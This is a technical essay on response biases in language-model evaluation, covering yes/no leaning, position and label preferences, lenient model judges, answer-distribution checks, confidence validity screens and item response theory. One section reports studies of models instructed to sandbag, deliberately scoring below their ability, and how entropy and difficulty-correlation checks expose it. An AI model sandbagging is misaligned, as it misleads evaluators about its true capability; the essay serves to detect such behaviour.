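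The theory assumes that each item provides some amount of evidence for yes. Over the yes-keyed items, this evidence follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. Over the no-keyed items, it follows a second distribution of the same width with a lower mean. The distance between the two means is the *sensitivity*, d′, which is zero for a respondent who can't tell the two kinds of item apart. The respondent says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed cutoff. The *criterion*, c, is the distance of that cutoff from the midpoint between the means. It is negative for someone who says yes readily and positive for someone who says no readily. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

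H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

Writing z for the inverse of Φ and solving for the two unknowns gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

Accuracy on the no-keyed items is 1 − F = Φ(d′/2 + c), so the lower of the two accuracies is

floor = Φ(d′/2 − |c|).

The floor is above 0.5 only when |c| is less than half of d′. A low floor can therefore come from low sensitivity, or from a preference for yes or no that is too strong for the model's sensitivity.

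The table shows the results of applying these formulas to the accuracies Hasan and colleagues published for six models. None of the six gave a noticeable share of replies other than yes or no. The last two columns show d′ separately for affirmative and negated questions.

| Model | Floor | H | F | d′ | c | d′, affirmative | d′, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0.675 | 67.5% | 13.0% | 1.58 | 0.34 | 4.05 | 0.38 |
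| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.570 | 57.0% | 18.4% | 1.08 | 0.36 | 2.36 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 0.518 | 51.8% | 46.6% | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.76 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | 0.455 | 45.5% | 20.2% | 0.72 | 0.47 | 1.65 | −0.16 |
| Granite 3.2 8B (IBM) | 0.287 | 28.7% | 11.4% | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (Alibaba) | 0.095 | 93.8% | 90.5% | 0.22 | −1.42 | 0.87 | 0.17 |

GPT-5.4-mini falls short of a floor of 0.5 because it leans toward no, which pushes its hit rate below one half. Yet it said yes to 45.5% of the items where yes was correct (H) and to only 20.2% of those where yes was wrong (F). A model that ignored the content would have said yes equally often to both, so the difference shows some skill even without assuming normal distributions. Gemma 3 12B clears the floor with a difference of only five points between H and F, because it hardly leans at all. It therefore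 ranks above GPT-5.4-mini under this floor, even though GPT-5.4-mini has far more sensitivity. Qwen3-0.6B has little sensitivity and leans strongly toward yes.

Of the 29 models, 23 have an average of the two accuracies above 50%, but only nine have a floor above 0.5. Five of the 23 are less than two points above 50%, so their advantage may be noise. The floor is good at exposing a constant answer, but it undercounts the models with any skill.

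Pooling affirmative and negated questions hides a large difference between them. On affirmative questions, Opus 4.7 separated valid from invalid inferences well. On negated ones, it said yes about equally often whether the inference was valid or not. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse on negated questions, saying yes more often when yes was wrong than when it was right. A floor calculated from the affirmative questions alone is 0.671 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.449 for Gemma 3 12B, which reverses their order.

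But negation cannot explain all of the leaning. Hasan and colleagues found that only ten models exceeded 0.5 on the affirmative questions, and the affirmative-only floor correlated at 0.90 with the full one. Qwen3-0.6B said yes to 99.7% of valid affirmative questions and 97.0% of invalid ones. That difference of 2.7 points gives a d′ of 0.87, because z changes steeply when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

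### Questions that contain "not"

The 29 models together scored 29.2% on the negated wording "Does it not follow that...?", compared with between 48.8% and 58.4% on the other four negated wordings. In ordinary English, people often use this question to invite agreement, so a speaker who thinks the conclusion follows may well say yes, which the answer key counts as an error.

Reversing the answer key for this wording would raise the score from 29.2% to roughly 70%, depending on how many replies were neither yes nor no. The models scored 67.7% on "Does it follow that...?", so they probably read the two questions similarly. Gemma 4 31B averaged 50% over the two forms, which is what a model would score if it gave the same answer to both. Braun expected the same ambiguity from "don't you agree".

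Hasan and colleagues tested the wording directly by comparing "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefixed words and 33.6% with the separate "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored about 27%, because roughly that share of the inferences was invalid. Sonnet scored lower than that, so it was still telling valid from invalid inferences but giving the opposite of the correct answer.

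"Does it not follow" makes up a fifth of the negated questions behind the published floors. A model that gets all of these wrong can lose up to 20 points in each negated cell. Gemma 4 31B, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were each at least 60 points less accurate on this wording than on the other negated wordings, so their floors understate how well they can answer clear questions.

### Separating word, position and verdict

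A model may lean toward yes because it favors the word "yes", the option listed first (usually "yes"), or the answer that affirms what the question asserts. Any of these preferences would produce the same answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated them in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run with different amounts of reasoning for a total of 23 configurations. The experiment used 1.35 million prompts about 20 moral dilemmas, and the main results cover 18 of the dilemmas.

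The first design asks whether the model approves of a course of action or whether it opposes it. Endorsing the action takes a "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the second. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when that takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and pull = p₊ − p₋.

A consistent model endorses the action equally often either way, so its pull is zero. The pull also equals the sum of the two shares of "yes" answers, minus one. On questions with an answer key, the same calculation gives H + F − 1, the measure of bias that Hasan and colleagues use.

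Huang also swapped the order in which the two answers appeared. When "yes" comes first, a pull toward it combines the effect of the word with the effect of first place. When "no" comes first, the position effect works in the opposite direction. Writing d_yf and d_nf for the pulls in the two orders,

d_yf = word + position and d_nf = word − position,

so that

word = (d_yf + d_nf)/2 and position = (d_yf − d_nf)/2.

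With thinking switched off, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "yes" only 4.5% of the time across the two opposite questions when "yes" came first, a pull of −0.91. Of that pull, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position, so the model leaned toward "no" and toward whichever answer came last.

The word term still combines the word "yes" with the act of affirming. The second design therefore told the model to answer with letters, for example A for yes and B for no. Huang varied the verb, the letter that stood for yes, and the order of the answers, which makes eight versions of each question. To see how this works, score each reply Y = 1 if it affirms and Y = −1 if it rejects. Let V be 1 for "approve" and −1 for "oppose". Let G be 1 when A stands for yes and −1 when B does. Let O be 1 when the affirmative answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. Then

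- verdict = average of Y
- stance = average of V × Y
- label = average of G × Y
- position = average of O × Y

Each setting occurs equally often, so the other preferences cancel out in each average. For instance, a model that always answers A affirms in half of the versions. Its verdict term is 0 and its label term is 1.

| Term | Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
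| Pull with "yes" first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position, yes/no answers | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| Label, A/B answers | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Position, A/B answers | −0.08 | −0.07 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased when it answered yes or no, but when it answered with letters, it had a verdict preference of 0.42, meaning it affirmed about 71% of the time when a consistent model would have affirmed half the time. The preference also appeared when digits or plus and minus signs replaced the letters. Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with a large pull in the yes/no design but a verdict preference close to zero.

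The word term in the first design includes any pull toward affirming, although Huang argues that balancing a yes/no question can't expose a verdict preference. If the effects simply add, Luna's word term of −0.03 implies a pull of about 0.45 against the word "yes", which would cancel its 0.42 pull toward affirming. It is also possible that Luna affirms more readily when it answers in letters or symbols.

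A further experiment suggests that wording matters a great deal. Instead of swapping "approve" and "oppose", Huang used two fully rewritten questions, one for each course of action. Luna's verdict preference fell from between 0.38 and 0.42 to between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on the symbols, and none of the smaller values was distinguishable from zero. Sonnet 4.5's preference moved only from −0.91 to −0.96. Sonnet's lean toward "no" is therefore the more robust result, but its exact size is uncertain because only 42.6% of the planned sets of yes/no prompts produced complete, usable answers, and its figures with letters come from just 11 dilemmas.

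More reasoning reduced both preferences. Sonnet 4.5's pull moved 0.70 closer to zero with a thinking budget. Luna's verdict preference fell to 0.32 at low reasoning effort and 0.22 at high effort. Luna's pull in the yes/no design stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 throughout, so an evaluator using only that design would have missed the change.

Huang also had most of the models state their decision in their own words, without answer options, and used two other models to classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. These stances agreed well with the models' ratings on numerical scales (a median correlation of 0.87), so the models had fairly stable views that the yes/no format had obscured.

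### Why results on MMLU can look different

None of this contradicts Li and colleagues, who found almost even accuracy across answer positions on MMLU when some recent models reasoned first. The MMLU questions have known answers, and strong models know most of them. Huang's results show why that matters. In the model that Huang fitted to the answers,

p₊ = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s)) and p₋ = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − m)/s)),

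where θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, measured separately with rating scales, m is the strength of the pull, and s is how gradually the answers change as the stance changes.

Suppose m and s are both 0.2. When the model is undecided on a dilemma (θ = 0), p₊ is 73% and p₋ is 27%, a difference of 46 points. When it is fully decided (θ = 1), both probabilities exceed 98% and the difference is under two points. The preference is equally strong in both cases, but it changes the answer only when the model is close to undecided. Gemini 3 Flash had a small overall pull in Huang's test, but it was close to undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas, so a preference would have had little effect on its answers.

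The amount of reasoning differs too, since Hasan and colleagues suppressed it as far as they could. The tasks also call for different kinds of choice, and a model with no preference among letters or answer positions may still favour affirming or rejecting a statement. None of these studies varied all three factors on the same models, so the relative importance of the factors is unknown.

### Judges that approve too readily

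Developers often use one model to judge another's outputs, and a judge that decides between "valid" and "invalid" can also favour one answer. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge each piece of feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models so that the researchers could check the judges against those labels.

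A judge's *true-positive rate* is the share of valid outputs it approves, and its *true-negative rate* is the share of invalid outputs it rejects. In signal detection terms, these are H and 1 − F. Most of the judges had true-positive rates above 96%, but their true-negative rates were typically below 25%.

Overall accuracy hides this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of valid feedback and rejected exactly 25% of invalid feedback would be right on 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 90.7% of the outputs. A judge that approved everything without reading it would score 92.5%. If half of the outputs were invalid, the first judge's accuracy would be 60.5%.

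The lean also inflates the scores of the models under test. If a share g of a model's outputs is valid, the judge approves a share

g × (true-positive rate) + (1 − g) × (1 − true-negative rate).

With the same judge, a model whose outputs are 90% valid gets an approval rate of 93.9%, and one whose outputs are 60% valid gets 87.6%. The 30-point difference in validity shrinks to a 6.3-point difference in approval, so an evaluator could easily think the second model is only slightly weaker than the first.

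Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true-negative rate, 53.5%, but also the lowest true-positive rate, 83.8%. Its d′ is about 1.07, almost the same as for a judge with a true-positive rate of 96% and a true-negative rate of 25%. Gemini was therefore stricter than such a judge but, by d′, no better at telling good feedback from bad. On the actual mixture of outputs, Gemini's accuracy would be about 82%, lower than the more lenient judge's, so choosing by accuracy would favour the lenient judge.

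The judges' low true-negative rates could come from a preference for the word "valid" or from missing errors despite examining the feedback carefully. Jain and colleagues did not reverse the question or swap the labels, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. More than a quarter of the invalid outputs were approved by all 14 judges, so no vote among them could have rejected those outputs.

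Voting did help with some of the others. A majority vote of the judges had a true-negative rate of 19.2%. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges called it invalid raised this to 30.9%, while the true-positive rate remained high at 95.5%. Jain and colleagues got better estimates by using human labels to work out each judge's two rates and then correcting the approval rates with the formula above. With human labels for five of the feedback-writing models, their largest error in estimating the sixth model's share of valid outputs was 1.2 percentage points. Without human labels, the same method was off by as much as 15.8 points.

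## Answer distributions and sensitivity to question difficulty

Reversing questions and reordering options reveal a model's preference for certain answers because the model answers the same item more than once. But evaluators often have only one finished run, with one answer per item. Survey researchers are in a similar position once they have the questionnaires back, and they have developed checks for people who ticked boxes without reading.

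### Survey checks that carry over

In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) compared 14 of these checks in five experiments. Some test for too little variation, such as a long run of identical answers. Others test for contradictions, such as agreement with two opposite statements. The rest compare a person's pattern of answers with everyone else's, or use the time the person took.

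Long runs of identical answers can indicate inattention in human respondents. In the survey behind *More than just noise*, the longest run averaged 15.15 answers among respondents who failed an attention check and 9.27 among the others. People work down the page and can repeat what they ticked last. A benchmark program usually sends each item in a new conversation, so the model has no previous answer to repeat. The order of items in the results file is therefore arbitrary, and sorting the file by subject could lengthen or shorten the longest run without changing any answers. Runs are meaningful for models only if the evaluator puts many items in one prompt.

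Careless people tend to answer quickly, but a model may answer quickly because the item is easy. In *Turkish MMLU Pro*, Bayram (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 12,000 Turkish questions with ten options each. The model was right on 96.2% of the items it answered without reported reasoning and on 64.1% of those it reasoned about.

Low variation can be measured in models as well, but option letters have no natural order, so researchers have to count each letter instead of measuring the spread of a person's ratings. Contradictions can also be measured, but this requires extra prompts, such as Huang's "approve" and "oppose" questions. *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* notes that each survey index responds to only one kind of careless behaviour, so researchers usually combine several. Indexes for models are limited in the same way, so it makes sense to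 combine them too.

### Entropy, modal share and distance from a reference

Let p_j be the share of a model's answers at position j, with K options per item. The usual measure of how evenly the answers spread is the *normalised entropy*,

entropy = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)/log K,

where a position that the model never chooses adds zero. The entropy is 1 when the model chooses every position equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one. The *modal share* is simply the largest p_j. Cloe, the compressed model that answered A on 98.6% of MMLU, had a modal share of 0.986 and an entropy of about 0.06.

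Two further measures compare the answers with a reference distribution q_j, such as the answer key or the same model's answers to another prompt. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of |p_j − q_j| over all positions. It equals the share of answers that would have to move to make the two distributions match. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both distributions with their midpoint, m_j = (p_j + q_j)/2:

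JS = ½ × sum of p_j log(p_j/m_j) + ½ × sum of q_j log(q_j/m_j).

Using entropy alone means comparing a model's answers with an even spread across the options, which can be misleading. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one misspelt Korean sentence among up to 100. In the easier version with 100 options, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was right 99% of the time, yet its entropy was only 0.895. A screen that flags anything below 0.90 would have flagged this nearly perfect model, because the correct answers were unevenly spread across the option positions and the model's answers followed them.

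Lee and Son avoid this problem by taking the share of a model's answers that fall in the first ten places and subtracting the share of correct answers that fall there. The excess for Gemini 3 Pro was 0.5 percentage points with easy distractors (the wrong options) and 1.6 with harder ones. It rose from 9.1 to 52.6 points for HyperCLOVA X Think and from 1.9 to 31.2 for EXAONE 4.0, both Korean models. With four options and the harder distractors, these two models still scored 92.6% and 81.2%. Their tendency to fall back on early options became obvious only when the task was hard enough to produce many errors.

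### The error-only test

On an ordinary benchmark, correct answers can almost completely hide a fallback. If a model solves 80% of four-option items with a balanced key and answers C on the rest, it chooses C on 40% of the items and A, B and D on 20% each. The normalized entropy of its answers is then 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The table shows how the measures change with the share of items solved.

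| Share solved | Accuracy | C among all answers | Entropy | C among errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 32.5% | 0.99 | 100% |
| 80% | 85.0% | 40.0% | 0.96 | 100% |
| 60% | 70.0% | 55.0% | 0.85 | 100% |
| 40% | 55.0% | 70.0% | 0.68 | 100% |
| 20% | 40.0% | 85.0% | 0.42 | 100% |

The entropy falls below 0.90 only once the model fails to solve about a third of the items. The system in *PageRecall* is a real example, with an entropy of 0.93 even though 22 of its 50 answers were D. The majority vote over reordered options changed four answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, but the entropy rose only to 0.95.

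The last column suggests the remedy, which is to look at the errors separately. The comparison needs some care, because an error can't fall on the key position. If a model guesses evenly and gets a four-option item wrong, each of the three wrong positions has a chance of one third. Bayram's measure allows for this item by item. For position j,

excess = share of errors at j − average, over the wrong items, of e_j,

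where e_j is 0 if the key is at j and 1/(K − 1) otherwise. The C strategy makes errors only on items keyed A, B or D, so even guessing would put a third of these errors at C. All of them are at C, an excess of 66.7 points.

GPT-6 Astra's answers to Bayram's questions were spread almost evenly across the options, with an entropy of 0.999. But its errors included an excess of As of 4.9 percentage points, or about 110 of 2,220 errors. This excess is too large to be explained by chance, though it makes up less than 1% of all 12,000 answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B had a larger excess of 10.9 points and, with an accuracy of only 34.8%, a lower entropy of 0.886. Google's Gemma 4 E4B had an excess of just 0.1 points, although it was much less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. A model's score therefore doesn't show whether it prefers A.

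The test needs enough errors. *PageRecall*'s 50 questions produced only eight, which is too few to show anything but an extreme preference.

It also assumes that the distractors are equally tempting, or at least that the tempting ones are spread evenly over the positions. If the most plausible distractor in a benchmark is usually at C, a model with no preference for C will still make too many C errors. Models respond to the quality of distractors. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) found that the distractor closest in meaning to the correct answer had a selection rate of 42.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Since the model was right on 67.8% of the items, this rate must be a share of its errors. An even spread over three distractors would give 33.3%.

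A distractor may also be correct. Bayram built ten-option items by adding five options from other questions to the original five. For a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?", many borrowed options will also be right. On 981 items that GPT-6 Astra answered in both versions, its accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. It chose a borrowed option on 102 of the 115 items that it got right only in the five-option version. Two reviewers each checked 200 of the ten-option items. One found both the official answer and a borrowed option defensible in 43 items, and the other in 15, though Bayram could not establish whether the reviewers had used AI tools.

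Because Bayram shuffled the options, these flawed distractors should not favour A by themselves, but they could still contribute to the excess of A errors. If two options are correct and the model picks whichever comes first, its "errors" will be concentrated near the top of the list. The excess would then reflect how the model chooses between two correct answers rather than how it guesses when it doesn't know. Shuffling the options again would show whether the errors follow a position or an option, but it would not fix a question with two correct answers.

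### Models told to answer badly

Three studies by Cacioli show how these indices behave when the way a model answers changes drastically. Cacioli looked for signs of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In the experiments, Cacioli told small models to do badly and compared their answers with those from an ordinary run on the same items.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) instructed three models to underperform on 2,000 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. A model that recognised the correct answers and avoided them would score below 10%, the level of random guessing, but none of the 12 combinations of model and subject did. Qwen 2.5 7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini mostly did not follow the instruction. Meta's Llama 3 8B followed it by shifting its answers toward two letters, E (31.8% of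 answers) and F (26.1%), which lowered the entropy of its answer distribution from 0.977 to 0.793. Its accuracy rose by 32.7 points on physics questions whose correct answer was E and fell by 22.7 points on those whose correct answer was A.

The original order of the options might have explained this, if weak answers happened to be at E and F. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the same models on the same 2,000 items with each item's options rotated. Llama 3 8B, again the only model to follow the instruction, chose E on 51.2% of the items in the original order and on 49.9% after rotation. The total variation distance between these two sets of answers was 0.025, compared with 0.481 between the ordinary run and the run with the instruction. Cacioli also reports Jensen–Shannon values of 0.027 and 0.386. These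 appear to be square roots of the divergence, because the divergence itself can't be larger than the total variation distance, and 0.027 is larger than 0.025.

After rotation, the model was right on 72.1% of the items whose correct answer was E and 4.3% of those whose correct answer was A. Its overall accuracy was 38.0% in the ordinary run and about 22% under the instruction. An evaluator who saw only the 22% would have taken it for a weak model with a little knowledge of every subject.

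### Concentrated answers that still depend on content

Llama 3 8B still used the content of the questions. It chose E on 49.9% of all questions, and if it had ignored their content, it would have chosen E about as often on the questions where E was correct. Instead, it chose E on 72.1% of them.

Llama 3 8B gave the same letter before and after the options were rotated on 37.3% of the items, and followed the same option to its new position on 19.7%. If the model had drawn each answer at random from its overall letter shares, regardless of the item, the letters would have matched on about 31% of the items and the answer would have followed the option on about 8%. Cacioli had decided in advance that a same-letter rate above 50% would count as evidence of a fixed position rule, and the result fell short. But a strong pull toward E, F and G can leave the letter totals almost unchanged while the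 content determines which items get which of the three letters.

If content and position both add to an option's score, a model with a large position bonus for E will choose E on most items and another option only when the content strongly favours it. Its answers will be concentrated on E, but the exceptions will still provide information about what the model knows.

A check for *content engagement*, evidence that the answers depend on the question's content, therefore has to use something other than the letter counts. Cacioli (2026) used the *difficulty–accuracy correlation* in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*. This is the rank correlation ρ, over items, between an item's difficulty and whether the model got it right. A model that uses the content should do worse on harder items, so ρ should be negative, whereas ρ should be close to zero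 if the model ignores the content. This resembles a survey check that correlates one person's answers with the group's average answers.

Cacioli gave two Llama models the same 2,000 items under an ordinary prompt and under six instructions to do badly. Cacioli used each model's run under the ordinary prompt to measure how difficult the items were for that model. The table gives the results.

| Instruction, in general terms | Entropy, Llama 3 8B | ρ, Llama 3 8B | Entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | ρ, Llama 3.1 8B |
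|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request | 0.92 | −0.57 | 0.92 | −0.58 |
| Explicit request | 0.70 | −0.37 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Imitation of a weaker model | 0.53 | −0.18 | 0.50 | −0.29 |
| Reversal of the task | 0.86 | −0.12 | 0.84 | −0.27 |
| Two-step instruction | 0.01 | +0.07 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Choice of the least likely option | 0.80 | −0.17 | 0.62 | −0.22 |

With the explicit request, Llama 3 8B chose E on 49.6% of the items, but ρ was still −0.37. Each model answered each item only once in the ordinary run, so "difficulty" here just means whether the model got the item right or wrong in that run. Together with accuracies of 38.4% in the ordinary run and 21.7% with the request, the correlation implies that, when given the request, the model was right on about 41% of the items it had solved in the ordinary run and about 10% of the others.

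Cacioli's entropy screen flagged a set of answers if the entropy was below 0.90 and the modal share above 0.40. The difficulty check classified answers as content-blind if ρ was between −0.05 and 0.05. For each model, the two checks gave the same result on three of the six instructions. In nearly all the other cases, as with the explicit request, the answers were concentrated but still depended on content.

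One disagreement has a different explanation. Under the two-step instruction, Llama 3 8B chose option I on 99.9% of the items, yet its ρ of +0.07 was just large enough to count as content engagement. A model that always chooses I is right only when the correct answer is I, so the correlation can only arise because those items were slightly harder in the ordinary run. This is consistent with accuracy in that run, which fell a little toward the end of the option list.

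The same flaw causes a much more serious mistake if a model answers C to everything in both runs. It will be right on the same items both times, so ρ will be −1 even though its answers don't depend on the questions. Llama's ordinary answers were spread nearly evenly across the options, so the effect was probably small here. Cacioli also tried averaging difficulty over the two models, which changed ρ by at most 0.031, but two Llama models may share preferences. A better safeguard is to compute the correlation separately for each key position, because a constant answer is then always right or always wrong and can't produce a correlation.

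Passing the difficulty check does not rule out a fallback either. The model that solves 80% of the items and answers C on the rest will usually fail the harder ones, so its ρ will be clearly negative. It also passes the entropy screen, and its fallback is detectable only from its errors.

### Null prompts and the default answer

Cacioli also gave the two Llama models four null prompts, each on 200 items. When asked for a random letter, both models always answered E. When given only the answer format, both always answered I, the letter they had moved to under the two-step instruction. When given real options with a nonsense question or a request to pick any option, they spread their answers almost evenly, with entropies between 0.907 and 0.960.

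A model may therefore have several defaults, depending on how the evaluator removes content from the prompt. Jeong and colleagues send a null prompt many times to estimate how often a model prefers each position, but that estimate may not hold for other null prompts. Under the explicit request, Llama 3.1 8B chose option G on 64.3% of the items, which we could not have predicted from option E or option I. A match between a model's fallback and its answer to a null prompt is good supporting evidence, but we can conclude little from a mismatch.

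The evidence from all three studies is limited. The strong shifts appeared in two related models with 8 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. Cacioli mostly used *greedy decoding*, in which the model always outputs its most probable next piece of text. In the rotation study, the preference for E and F persisted when the model sampled its answers more randomly. The options were always lettered A to J in order, so the results don't distinguish a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain positions. The models were also told to do badly, and a model that tries to answer correctly but can't may behave differently.

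### Validity scales for stated confidence

A model's stated confidence can also follow a fixed habit, so it is worth checking before using it. If the confidence is informative, an evaluator can pick out the answers the model was unsure of and count how often it chose each letter among them, even without an answer key.

Clinical personality questionnaires face a similar problem with people who answer "true" to everything or deny every difficulty. They include *validity scales*, which psychologists read before any other result. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) adapted these scales to language models, and in November *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) replaced the first version with a corrected one. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it. The main indices are

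- L = the share of wrong answers that the model keeps
- Fp = the share of correct answers that the model withdraws
- J = (1 − L) − Fp.

J is positive if the model withdraws wrong answers more often than correct ones. It equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate from signal detection theory, with "keep" counting as "yes". The screen classifies the confidence as invalid if L is at least 0.95, Fp is at least 0.50 or J is negative, provided that the statistical uncertainty is small enough. It classifies the confidence as valid only if J is reliably above zero, and as indeterminate in all other cases.

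Cacioli tested the rules on 11 synthetic respondents with known policies, simulating each one 2,000 times on 500 items. The table shows how often the screen classified five of them as valid or invalid.

| Policy | Keeps correct / wrong answers | Valid, 40 errors | Invalid, 40 errors | Valid, 150 errors | Invalid, 150 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 100% / 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
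| Keep almost everything | 97% / 97% | 4% | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| Random, mostly keep | 80% / 80% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Weakly informative | 90% / 75% | 77% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Inverted | 20% / 80% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The first version of the screen passed the respondent that kept a random 80% of its answers, because the rules tested only for extreme habits. Requiring evidence that confidence tracked correctness fixed the problem. The simulations also show that accurate models are hard to judge, because the screen needs at least 35 errors to certify that a model keeps everything, and 139 if L is exactly 0.95.

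The screen classified 15 of 20 real models as valid, four as indeterminate and one as invalid on 452 two-option items. The invalid one, DeepSeek-R1, withdrew 94.6% of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but 24 errors are too few for a firm verdict. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the items, only six models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. Cacioli had also chosen some of the screen's rules using the same data, so these verdicts are only descriptive and don't validate the screen.

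Some apparent habits came from the software. The first version had reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more confident when it was wrong, mostly because the program had recorded 71 refusals as confident errors. Similarly, if a program fills in A whenever it can't read an answer, the model will seem to prefer A. Evaluators should remove such values before computing any of the indices.

When models state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, they mostly give very high numbers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions. On average, the models gave a confidence of 95 or more on 91.7% of their answers, and two never went below 50. The study used the older screen, which counted any confidence of 50 or more as high, and classified all seven models as invalid.

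The screen's results depend heavily on the cutoff of 50. In the corrected study, 33 models answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions each, and the median model gave a confidence of at least 90 on 91% of them. The screen classified 24 of the 33 models as invalid with a cutoff of 50, but 28 or 29 as valid with a cutoff of 90 or 95. Small differences near the top of the scale therefore carry information for most models, but not all. Gemma 3 1B gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions, and its confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

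The question format also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions to keep or withdraw an answer had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. When it gave a numerical confidence instead, the number was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 77% of the time, counting ties as half.

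## Guessing parameters in item response theory

The *three-parameter model* adds a floor to the two-parameter curve, so that the chance of success no longer falls toward zero for very weak models:

P = c + (1 − c) × two-parameter curve.

The *guessing parameter* c is the lowest chance of answering an item correctly, which applies to respondents of very low ability. For an item with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0, increasing c from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance of success from 18% to 39% at ability −1, but only from 82% to 86% at ability 1. When ability equals the item's difficulty, the chance rises from 50% to 62.5%.

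The *four-parameter model* adds an upper limit, d:

P = c + (d − c) × two-parameter curve.

If d is below 1, even the strongest respondents sometimes fail, perhaps because the question is ambiguous or its key is wrong.

*IRT Models for Ability-based Guessing* (San Martín, del Pino and De Boeck, 2005) describes a common reading of the three-parameter model. A respondent first tries to solve the item, succeeds with a probability p given by the two-parameter curve, and guesses only after failing. The chance of a correct answer is then p + (1 − p)c. The mixture formula for accuracy at key position j, s + (1 − s)r_j, has the same form, but r_j depends on the language model and the key position. The guessing parameter c depends only on the item, so every respondent who fails to solve it has the same chance of guessing correctly.

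That chance is below 1/K if a distractor is especially tempting, and above 1/K if respondents can rule out some options. So c describes how often guesses on an item succeed, but not which options respondents guess.

### Why c cannot describe a fixed answer

A model that always answers C gets every C-keyed item right and every B-keyed item wrong, and a model that always answers B does the reverse. But all the curves rise with ability, so whatever abilities an evaluator assigns, one of the two models should do at least as well as the other on every item. No values of a, b, c and d can therefore reproduce both rows of results.

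The habit affects the estimates. On an item that is too hard for the weakest models in a panel, the estimated c is roughly the share of those models that get it right. The table shows the expected result for a panel with four such models.

| Fallbacks of the four weak models | c, keyed A | c, keyed B | c, keyed C | c, keyed D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guess evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
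| Two always answer C, two guess evenly | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| All always answer C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each always answers a different letter | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average over the four letters is 0.25 in every row, so on a balanced benchmark neither the average c nor accuracy reveals a shared preference for one letter. If the weak models favour different letters, their preferences cancel out and c looks normal for every letter.

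A shared habit also changes how much each item counts. *Fisher information* measures how precisely an item locates a respondent's ability. For a respondent whose ability equals the item's difficulty, and with d = 1, it is

information = (a²/4) × (1 − c)/(1 + c).

In the second row of the table, a C-keyed item would carry only 30% as much information as an otherwise identical item keyed to another letter. An evaluator who built a short benchmark from the most informative items would therefore pick too few C-keyed ones, leaving the key unbalanced. Selecting the same number of items for each key letter would prevent this.

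### High guessing parameters and contamination

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted the four-parameter model to 12 language models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses two small neural networks. One takes a model's identity and outputs its ability, and the other takes an item's identity and outputs its a, b, c and d. The four-parameter formula combines these into a predicted chance of success, and training adjusts both networks to fit the predictions to the recorded right and wrong answers.

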